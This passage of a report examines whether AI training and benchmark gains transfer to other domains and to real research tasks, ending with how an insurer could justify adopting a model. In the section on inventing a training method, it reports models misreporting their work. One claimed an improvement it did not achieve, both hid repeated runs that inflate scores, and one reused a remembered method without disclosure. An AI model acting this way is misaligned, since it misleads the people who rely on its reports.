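Models improve at mathematics after training on almost any kind of task. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 26 points after training on mathematics, 24 after logic, 21 after science and 18 after puzzles. It may not even matter much whether the training problems have checkable answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on chat prompts, with a second model scoring the replies, improved performance in mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

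Yang and colleagues found a different pattern for logic. They used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. Accuracy reached 98 percent after training on these puzzles, but only 26 to 33 percent after training in the other domains. Training in the other domains therefore did not provide the main thing the model lacked on these puzzles.

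"Logic" may be too broad a name for what the successful models learned. Li and colleagues gave the same kind of practice to a version of Qwen2.5 already trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy on knights and knaves rose from 10 to 99 percent, but its accuracy on grid puzzles, where the solver uses clues to match people with houses or pets, fell from 32 to 18 percent. This would be a strange result if both puzzles depended mainly on one logical ability.

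Questions about tables are closer to the insurer's problem. Cheng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on all six domains together, including questions from two collections about tables. On one collection's test questions, it scored 74 percent, about 20 points more than similar models trained mainly on mathematics or science. On the other's, it led those models by at least 7 points. But on FinQA, a third collection, about companies' financial reports, it scored 35 percent, no better than the others. Practice on two collections of table questions did not noticeably help with a third, so practice on contest problems gives little reason to expect success on pricing sheets.

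### Conflicting results for mathematics and code

Training on mathematics often improves performance on code, and vice versa, but not reliably. Hu and colleagues compared 18 publicly available models with the earlier versions they were trained from. The models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in code, and those trained only on code gained 9.5 points in code and 15.4 in mathematics. But Li and colleagues found that training on mathematics lowered the average code score.

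That average combines a gain on one test with a loss on another. After the model practiced on one set of mathematics problems, its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, rose from 70 to 82 percent. Its score on MBPP, a similar test, fell from 65 to 39 percent. A general loss of programming ability would probably have lowered both scores.

The template, the standard text around each question, could explain a difference of this size. Li and colleagues tested one puzzle-trained model on MBPP with three templates, and it scored 3, 52 and 64 percent. In another case, a model solved 73 percent of MATH500 with the template from its training and 2 percent with a different one. A lower score after training can therefore mean that the model has come to depend on a particular template, even if it can still do the task.

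The difficulty of the practice problems also matters. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, it scored 82 percent on HumanEval, the same as in Li and colleagues' experiment. When trained on mostly hard problems, it did better at mathematics but scored only 73 percent on HumanEval. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether training on mathematics helps with code, depending on which problems they chose.

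Training on the same problems in a different order can also produce different results. Yang and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and then science, and it scored 83 percent in mathematics and 41 percent in science. When they reversed the order, the scores were about 78 and 25 percent. The later mathematics training apparently undid much of what the model had gained from science. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes managing such effects by estimating, during training, whether the next parameter change from one domain would also help the others. It warns that the gains from the domain where a model is learning fastest may carry over to little else.

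Hu and colleagues' results for unfamiliar domains look more discouraging. Across the 18 models, accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the domains each developer had trained on and fell by an average of 3.2 points in others. Eight of the models got worse in their own domains, so they had no gain to transfer. Four of the ten that improved in their own domains also improved elsewhere. The separate results for the knowledge questions are more informative. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11 points in mathematics and 6 in code, but lost 0.3 points on questions about subjects like law and finance.

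### How much of the gain is new ability

Several of the largest gains were measured from starting scores too low to reflect the model's ability. GPQA, a science test, offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score about 25 percent. Yang and colleagues' model began at 8 to 11 percent, probably because it often gave answers that the marking program couldn't read. After training on mathematics it scored 20 percent, which is still below guessing, so the 9-point gain may not show transfer to science.

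On Li and colleagues' grid puzzles, the base Qwen2.5 model scored 0.3 percent, and training on mathematics raised this to 21 percent. But the instruction-tuned version scored 32 percent without that training, and training it on mathematics lowered its score slightly. This suggests that most of the base model's gain came from learning to respond in the required way.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports on models trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, first by imitating worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 13 percent to 55 percent after the first stage and to 65 percent after the second. The paper attributes the low starting score largely to the model not following the answer template, which it learned to do in the first stage. The 10-point gain in the second stage is therefore better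 evidence of transfer than the full 52-point gain.

Stojanovski and colleagues' results also raise this question. Their model gained 22 points in algebra after training on games, although it made little progress on the games themselves. The researchers suggest that it learned to work within constraints. But the training also rewarded correctly formatted answers, and a model seems unlikely to learn much about algebra from games it mostly failed to solve. Tests outside their collection gave mixed results. After practice on generated mathematics problems, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on a standard set of competition problems, while a Llama model of the same size gained 1.1, which could be due to chance. Both gained only half a point on school arithmetic.

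Cheng and colleagues describe even stronger evidence that training can bring out mathematical ability without teaching it. In earlier experiments, Qwen models improved at mathematics when researchers gave them random or deliberately wrong rewards, or trained them on a single problem. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the models must already have had most of the ability they needed. Other model families improved much less. Nearly all the models in the five studies are versions of Qwen or derived from it, so their large gains in mathematics may not be typical.

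Another way to look for new ability is to give the original and trained models many attempts at each problem. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the original model should catch up given enough attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that their original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one on AIME problems at 64 attempts per problem. On grid puzzles, the trained model solved problems that the original did not solve even with many attempts. They conclude that training mostly brought out existing ability in mathematics and taught something new in logic, but caution that these comparisons change with the settings used to pick tokens.

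This complicates the evidence for a shared ability, because mathematics, the domain with the most transfer, is also the one where the gains are most likely to come from removing an obstacle. In logic, where training seems to have taught the models something new, the effect was much narrower. A gain from removing an obstacle is still useful in practice, but it shows only that both tasks had the same obstacle.

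### Evidence from larger models

These experiments used small models. Most have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest has 32 billion, while some open models now have a trillion. Larger models might learn more general methods, or they might have fewer problems with answer formats and so show less apparent transfer.

The evidence does not clearly show how model size affects transfer. Cheng and colleagues saw much the same pattern at 32 billion parameters as at 7 billion, but on AIME problems the larger original model never matched its trained version, however many attempts it had. This suggests that more of the larger model's gain in mathematics was new. Hu and colleagues report that, as size increased, gains grew more in the trained domains than outside them, but the results were uneven. In one model family, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 30 points in the domain it was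 trained on and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter model gained about 25 points both in its trained domain and elsewhere.

None of the five studies trained one of today's leading commercial models, so their results don't rule out that practice in mathematics has made such a model better at insurance tasks. They are still a reason to ask for evidence when someone claims it has.

Psychologists have studied the same question in people for more than a century. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practice estimating the areas of rectangles, and found that they improved much less at estimating other sizes and shapes. They concluded that practice in one task helps with another only to the extent that the two have "identical elements". Later researchers distinguished near transfer, to similar tasks, from far transfer, to very different ones. Training people's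 working memory improves their scores on similar memory tests, but well-controlled studies have found little or no benefit for reasoning or schoolwork. The results for logic puzzles in AI look similar. Those for mathematics look more like far transfer, but some of the gain may come from AI learning how to give an answer, which people in transfer experiments usually know before they start.

### Choosing text to match benchmarks

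Before reinforcement learning, a model goes through pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The choice of text also affects which tasks the model does well. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) shows this using text selected to resemble particular benchmarks.

The method compares a sample of web pages with benchmark questions and scores each page by how closely it matches any of them. A simple program then learns to predict these scores so it can rank billions of other pages. In the main experiments, the researchers kept the top tenth of the text and used it to train models with 7 billion parameters. They matched the text either to ten standard benchmarks or to 39 different ones. For comparison, they used an established filter that selects text resembling well-written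 explanations and instructions.

| How the researchers chose the text | Average on the 10 standard benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| To match the 10 standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| To match the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Established filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The model trained on text matched to the ten standard benchmarks scored highest of the three on those benchmarks and lowest on the rest. Someone who saw only the ten benchmark scores would therefore pick the least broadly capable model. The differences are only about two points, but each model had the same amount of training, so doing better on one set meant doing worse on the other. Leaked test questions are unlikely to be the cause, because the researchers matched the text to the benchmarks' practice questions, and matching it to the test questions instead gave almost the same result.

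Choosing training text to match a single benchmark had much larger effects. A model trained on text matched to HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, scored 62 percent on it but 29 percent on MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge on which guessing would score 25 percent. A model trained on text matched to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, scored 48 percent on MMLU. Text chosen for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, was as good for training a model to predict the last word of a passage as text chosen for that task.

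These results fit the idea that tasks share some skills and not others. If a single ability governed all performance, it would be hard to explain why text that was excellent for one benchmark left the model close to guessing on another. But as the researchers matched text to more of the 39 benchmarks, scores on the ten standard ones, which did not improve at first, rose steadily after the first five. A developer can therefore improve performance on tasks it has not targeted by targeting many different ones, and such broad training is a better reason to expect transfer than success on one benchmark.

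### Giving every model the same practice

If developers prepare their models for different tests, a ranking may show which model had the most relevant practice. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposed correcting for this by giving every model the same practice before testing it, using questions similar to the test questions but not the test questions themselves. Researchers now call this method train-before-test.

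Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Among models pretrained with the same amount of computation, those from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and 19 points higher on the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant.

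The researchers also recreated the original gap by training only some of the older models on these questions. Those models then led the untrained older ones by about as much as the newer models had. In another experiment, the researchers used two benchmarks that score a model by which full answer it gives the highest probability. Newer models had no clear advantage on these benchmarks until the questions were rewritten in the multiple-choice style of MMLU. The content was the same in both formats, so memorized test questions are an unlikely explanation. The newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

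Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after practice. If ties are ignored, two benchmarks on average ordered about 88 percent of pairs the same way, up from 76 percent. One principal component accounted for 86 percent of the variation in the scores after practice.

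This seems to favor the "deep" explanation, that a single ability lies behind most scores, but the results also show signs of more specific abilities. Before practice, the rankings on the two mathematics benchmarks agreed at 0.55, about as well as they did with rankings in other subjects. Afterwards they agreed at 0.84 with each other and at 0.66 to 0.77 with the other subjects. Equal practice made all the rankings more alike and also made a distinct mathematical component easier to see.

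Practice data is not always available. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, March 2026) presents a version that needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practices on that question by reinforcement learning. It then answers each of the benchmark's own questions 32 times, and training rewards its most common answer to each, whether or not it is right. After this training, the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

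The single known answer can be essential. On a benchmark of medical diagnosis, one model that skipped the first step learned to give consistent answers by answering "appendicitis" in 99.93 percent of cases. Several models trained with both steps improved greatly, and two of them did about as well as doctors when given all the information about each patient.

Wang and Heckel also compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with versions that other researchers had trained further in mathematical reasoning. These versions' published scores were an average of 27 points higher than the original's. After all the models had the same practice, the gap almost disappeared, although a version trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task.

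The method gives that conclusion some support. Apart from the first question, the model never learns which answers are correct, so it can improve only by using what it already knows more consistently. But the practice is reinforcement learning on mathematics, which is also how developers had trained several of the other versions, so the original model may have caught up by acquiring the same ability in the same way. The tests also cut off each answer at about 3,000 tokens, which may have handicapped models that reason at length.

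More consistent rankings are not direct evidence that training on one task improves performance on another. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, and tested each copy only on the benchmark it was trained for. The shared dimension they found is a model's potential to do well after such training, which they distinguish from its performance as released. Their models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and larger models usually learn more from the same training on any subject. Size could explain much of the agreement between rankings, as it does for ordinary benchmark scores.

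The method would help the insurer choose a model to train. If the company has a thousand old pricing sheets with known errors, a model that learns well from practice on other tasks will probably also learn well from these. If the analyst plans to use a model without further training, a ranking made after practice could be misleading, because the top model may have needed practice that it won't get.

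## AI systems tested on unfamiliar research tasks

Most of the models in the training experiments were small and were evaluated on standard tests. During 2026, companies and outside researchers gave much stronger AI systems real research work, often on questions with no published answers. People had already credited these systems with capabilities such as mathematical reasoning or AI research, based on other tests. The results show how well those claims predicted performance on this work, although each result has more than one possible explanation.

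### From contest problems to open problems

Before the autumn of 2026, evidence that AI systems could reason mathematically came mostly from contests and benchmarks. One system had scored above the gold-medal cutoff at the 2026 olympiad. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems. The people who wrote these problems knew the answers, whereas someone working on an open problem does not know which methods will help, or even whether a proof exists.

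AI systems then solved several open problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Navier–Stokes problem and the "dying percolation conjecture", which concerns random networks. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

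These results show that AI systems can do important research mathematics, but they don't show whether contest skill carried over to research. The models that produced the proofs are newer than those that earned most of the contest scores, and their developers may have trained them on research problems.

People also contributed to some of the proofs. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as having guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". That proof is therefore evidence about Claude working with an expert, at least in the early stages. But expert guidance was not always necessary. According to Chandra and colleagues, people with no formal mathematical expertise prompted the agents that solved some open problems. (An agent is a model in a harness that lets it use tools.)

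Research tasks also differ from contests in the amount of computation used. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. A single agent's contest score is weak evidence of what thousands of agents can do together when a computer can reject their faulty proofs.

The announcements also leave out how often systems failed. Five solved problems would mean a success rate of 50 percent if a company had tried ten, but 1 percent if it had tried 500. Someone with an open problem would need that rate to estimate the chance that a system could solve it.

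### Fifty physics calculations

Chandra and colleagues reported every result on a fixed set of problems, so their study gives a success rate. They collected 50 research problems from experts in many areas of theoretical physics, asking for problems whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and not publicly available. A world expert in the right specialty could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but no single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them.

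Contributors often took a problem from one of their own recent papers and changed it. One such paper was about black holes in five dimensions, and the new problem was to calculate a similar quantity in four. The solver has to find or remember the original method, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically without making errors at points where they break down. Chandra and colleagues call such work "turn-the-crank" research because it extends a known result with known techniques.

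Five agents attempted the problems, once with web access and once without. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems with the web and 46 without it, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model, solved 27 with the web and 25 without it.

In earlier tests on university physics problems from the benchmark *Physics* (2025), GPT-6 Astra scored 90.4 percent and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 88.2 percent. Their similar scores did not predict similar performance on the research calculations, where Astra solved nearly all and DeepSeek's model about half. The university benchmark may have become too easy to show differences between strong models. The harness may also explain part of the gap, since Chandra and colleagues ran DeepSeek's model in Codex, a coding tool that OpenAI built for its own models.

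Each agent attempted each problem once per condition. If the problems were independent draws from a larger population, 49 successes out of 50 would be consistent with a true success rate from about 89 to nearly 100 percent. The problems are not fully independent, because some form a linked set in which an early mistake can make several answers wrong. GLM 5.3, another open model, made such a mistake when it had web access, which largely explains why it solved 21 problems with the web and 26 without.

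Leaked answers may explain some of the successes, but probably not most of them. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that a solution reached a developer's training data. But in several cases where GPT-6 Astra's answer differed from the contributor's, the contributor found an error in their own solution, and the model turned out to be right. A model that had memorized the contributor's solution would have repeated the error.

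Memory of published physics better explains part of the performance. The agents did almost as well without the web, even on problems that depended on detailed formulas from papers they had not been given. Recalling published work is a legitimate way to solve a physics problem, but it means the success may not extend to areas where little has been published.

With web access, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which asked it to find an equation that would produce a given curve, rather than solve an equation to get a curve. The wording also required some flexibility. No other agent solved the problem either. Chandra and colleagues think it should be possible to write more problems like this, so a collection with a different mix could have produced a much lower score.

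### Proteins from general-purpose models

The third case tested whether general reasoning and coding ability would transfer to designing proteins that attach to chosen targets. OpenAI had earlier used a specialized model for protein work, GPT-4b micro, which it trained on protein data and described in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*. There was already some evidence that general models could help, since SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol excelled at carrying out protein-design workflows.

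In November 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. In laboratory tests, proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2 showed evidence of binding across five targets. The overall success rate was about 11 percent, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026).

That rate can be useful because a laboratory can make many candidates and keep the ones that work. With 20 independent designs, the chance of at least one success would be about 90 percent, although some targets are much harder to bind than others.

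Specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the 11 percent success rate is for GPT-6.2 and those models together. Researchers could measure GPT-6.2's contribution by replacing it with a simple program, keeping the same specialized models, and comparing the success rates.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a new way to train AI. By then, agents had done well on many AI research tasks with a fixed score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluations in which agents beat human experts, for instance at using weaker models to train stronger ones.

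*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a research test given to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The target was SDPO, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each was given 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access, and was told to develop a new method that would beat a strong existing one.

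GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain after adjustment for its slow speed, or 35 percent on a generous reading. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model reported one. Sol seems to have achieved its small gain by copying methods it had already learned.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method look better. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average, even if the method does nothing. Transcripts show that both models recognized the problem. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

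Fable 5's result might be due to a restriction, since Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. But Fable 5 did very well on another task in the same field, in which the company Prime Intellect asked models to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. Fable 5 cut the number from 3,290 to 2,726, closing 82 percent of the gap to the human record of 2,600, and did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The limits evidently did not stop Fable 5 from using known techniques to improve training, though they may have affected its performance on Epoch AI's task more.

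Epoch AI's test also set an unusually high human standard. SDPO is a published success, and researchers have presumably tried many other ideas that failed. A typical researcher with the same 3,000 hours might not have matched SDPO either. The models fell short of a good human result, but the test doesn't show whether they did worse than an average attempt.

Newer models had an advantage because they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Neither model fully solved the task, so the difficulty lies in carrying out a research idea as well as thinking of one.

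### Research papers without a fixed score

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables receives data unlike the data it is meant to handle. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, rather than using a fixed score.

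Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in credit for calls to the model, and a separate budget for experiments. The authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents struggled when those ideas did not work at once. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few signals without success and concluded that no suitable signal existed, which a reviewer called "a huge leap".

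More time or money would probably not have helped much, because both agents finished with over half of their credit unspent. The agents also received criticism from software reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and their own review tool never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

The grades warrant caution because the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. There was also no comparison with a human researcher attempting either question in six days. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. However, the reviewers criticized the papers for using small, hand-picked datasets and drawing conclusions that did not follow, which are faults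 under almost any approach.

The researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness and saw most of the same failures. That agent managed its budget differently, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. The evidence comes from five runs on two questions, including two early trials. This is enough to show that a strong engineering record does not guarantee good research, but not to estimate how often agents would fail.

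### Task length in different domains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a measure that can be compared across kinds of work. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model has an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times people on each task, runs the model on it several times, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which one can write as

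*P* = σ(*c*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *c* sets how steeply the chance of success falls each time the task length doubles. When *t* = *h*, the chance is one half. If *c* is 0.6 and the horizon is ten hours, the expression inside σ must be 1.39 for an 80 percent chance. The task must then be 1.39 ÷ 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about two hours long.

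Most of METR's tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) extended the comparison to other fields and found that horizons grew exponentially there too, but from different levels. In preliminary results, models' horizons for operating a computer through its screen were about 100 times shorter than for contest mathematics, science questions or software. The levels are now out of date, but METR still expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several powers of ten. A model's horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of its horizon elsewhere.

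Measurement errors are too small to explain such a difference. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that a plausible systematic error in the human times would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, doubling a task's length does not always increase its difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that those taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes.

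Even within software, task length leaves much of the variation in AI success unexplained. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, which took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR suspects that messiness is one such feature. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models did worse on the messier ones. They also did much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. At 80 percent success, the estimates are 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' figures. The companies did not measure length and success exactly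 as METR does, so differences in method may explain some of the gap.

In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. For one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of these tests useful. Yet the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

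### Whether checkable answers explain the results

A popular explanation for this pattern is that AI systems succeed at unfamiliar work when answers can be checked automatically. Developers can use reinforcement learning on such tasks, and agents can try many approaches and discard the ones that fail. The table compares the cases by whether answers could be checked automatically and whether existing methods were enough.

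| Work | How graders checked it | Were known methods enough? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open problems in mathematics | Computer-checked proof | Apparently not | Several solved |
| Physics calculations | Comparison with a known number | Yes | 49 of 50 |
| Protein design | Laboratory test | Unclear | About 11 percent bound |
| Training a small model in fewer steps | Number of steps | Largely | 82 percent of the gap closed |
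| Inventing a training method | Test scores after training | No, by design | 15 percent of the human gain for one model, none for the other |
| Writing a research paper | Expert judgment | No | Both rejected |

A checkable answer is not enough for AI models to succeed at a task. Epoch AI's test is the clearest example, because the goal was explicit and the result was a number, but the models still fell far short. The backward physics problem is another example, since a computer can easily check whether an equation produces a given curve.

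An automatic check may not be necessary either. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a success that began with a fairly vague prompt. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the kinds of work that Epoch AI's staff do, including graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models scored 65 percent on average. That is only a partial success, but models that could do nothing without an automatic check would have scored far lower.

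The explanation also conflates two benefits of checkable answers. In the physics study, the agents could not compare their results with the answer key, so checkable answers helped only the graders during the test. If checkability helped the agents, it must have done so earlier, during training. In a Lean proof, by contrast, the system gets exact feedback while it works.

The quality of that feedback may matter more than its existence. A proof checker quickly accepts or rejects each step, and accepted steps stay correct. An experiment on a training method takes hours and gives a noisy score, so the system needs judgment to decide whether a poor score reflects a bad idea or chance. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the reviewers told the agents that something was wrong but could not tell them which new direction would work. If so, systems do best on unfamiliar work where fast, exact feedback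 can replace judgment.

This fits the six cases better, but it is easy to find a feature that fits six cases after seeing how they turned out. The cases also involve different models, budgets and amounts of human help. Many of the successes came from newer models than the failures, so progress over a few months could explain part of the pattern. Progress does not explain all of it, because the same model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 physics problems and still fell short of SDPO when it apparently remembered the method. A better test would give one system several new tasks that differ only in how exact the feedback is.

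### Whether the names were too broad

Defenders of the original capability claims could argue that the results of Kirgis and colleagues' study are unsurprising, because "AI research" covers reading papers, writing code, running experiments, choosing questions and deciding when to give up. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides the field into six categories and more than 60 tasks, and rates how far AI can automate each. If these are separate task families, the agents in the study succeeded in some and failed in others, and no capability failed to transfer.

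The example of physics supports this reply. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists also have to build theories, ask good questions and turn them into calculations. A problem with a checkable answer appears only near the end of that process. In their experience, agents are bad at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is equally interesting, though they have not measured this. If they are right, it would be more accurate to say that GPT-6 Astra can do physics calculations than that it can do physics.

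Narrower names also help explain how AI can speed up research that it cannot do alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's contribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But the estimate is compatible with the rejected papers, because systems that do the engineering well can save researchers a great deal of time while people choose the questions.

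People can defend any capability claim by narrowing it after each failure, until it covers only the tasks on which the system succeeded. Dividing tasks into families is therefore useful for prediction only if it is done before the test. The division can also be too fine. In April 2026, contest problems and research mathematics looked like separate families because the leading models did well on contest problems and badly on research mathematics. By November, AI systems had succeeded at both.

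Experts are not yet good at predicting which parts of an unfamiliar research task AI agents will do well. Before the results were known, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 of their collaborators what the agents would do. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, and engineering was what the agents did best.

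## What evaluators can claim about untested tasks

An evaluator who cannot predict how a model will do on a new task can still work out which claims the existing evidence supports. Following Kane, the evaluator lists every assumption needed to get from the score to the claim, then looks for evidence on each one. In the insurance case, the claim is that a model with a high contest score should check the company's prices.

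### From a contest score to a decision

The argument from the contest score needs at least six assumptions.

| Assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The marks are right | People re-mark a sample of the answers |
| The model would do as well on more contest problems | Scores on newly written problems, with a margin of error |
| Models that do well on contest problems also find faults in pricing sheets | Results on both tasks for many models of similar size and age |
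| The product that the insurer buys performs like the system in the test | A new test with the product's own tools, instructions and model version |
| Staff respond correctly to the model's reports | A count of the faults that remain after staff have finished |
| Using the model is better than what the insurer does now | A comparison of costs, including the cost of missed faults |

A developer can support the first two assumptions, but only the insurer can observe its own staff. The third assumption is about transfer. Kane holds that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not make up for weakness in another, so a more precise contest score would not strengthen the third assumption.

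The decision to use a model needs its own justification. Freiesleben and Zezulka say the decision must reflect the costs and benefits, treat different groups fairly and avoid harmful side effects. For instance, a model might save the insurer money overall but miss more of the faults that make young drivers pay too much. Staff might also stop checking figures themselves.

An argument can fail even with good evidence for each step. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an invented example from legal research. In one study, a model answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In another, lawyers catch 99 percent of the made-up citations in memos from an AI product. Together, these results don't establish that the reviewed memos are reliable, because neither study looked for missing cases. If the product omits an important case from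 20 percent of its memos, and the lawyers check only the citations they can see, a fifth of the final memos are defective.

Reynolds shows that the argument can also fail when both studies measure the same thing. Suppose an insurer has two models each write reports on the same 100 pricing sheets, and its staff review the reports.

| | Model with high contest score | Model with low contest score |
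|---|---|---|
| Reports with an error | 10 | 40 |
| Errors that staff catch | 7 | 38 |
| Reports still wrong after review | 3 | 2 |

Staff catch 45 of the 50 errors, or 90 percent. After review, the first model leaves more errors than the second because its errors are harder to spot. For example, it might accept an outdated figure in a well-written report, while the second model makes obvious slips in arithmetic. Someone who knew only the average catch rate and each model's error rate would instead expect one wrong report from the first model and four from the second. To predict a model's final error rate, the insurer has to multiply its error rate by the share of its own errors that staff miss.

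The insurer can avoid most of these assumptions by testing the product on its own past pricing sheets, with its own staff reviewing the results. Reynolds recommends such a test and describes one with 200 cases and a 3 percent limit on defects. If one case has a defect after review, the true rate is probably below 2.35 percent, and the product passes. If two do, the observed rate is only 1 percent, but the true rate could be as high as 3.11 percent, so the result is inconclusive. A pass would justify using the product for that kind of work, but showing that contest scores predict success on pricing sheets would require comparing several models.

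### Matching the evidence to the claim

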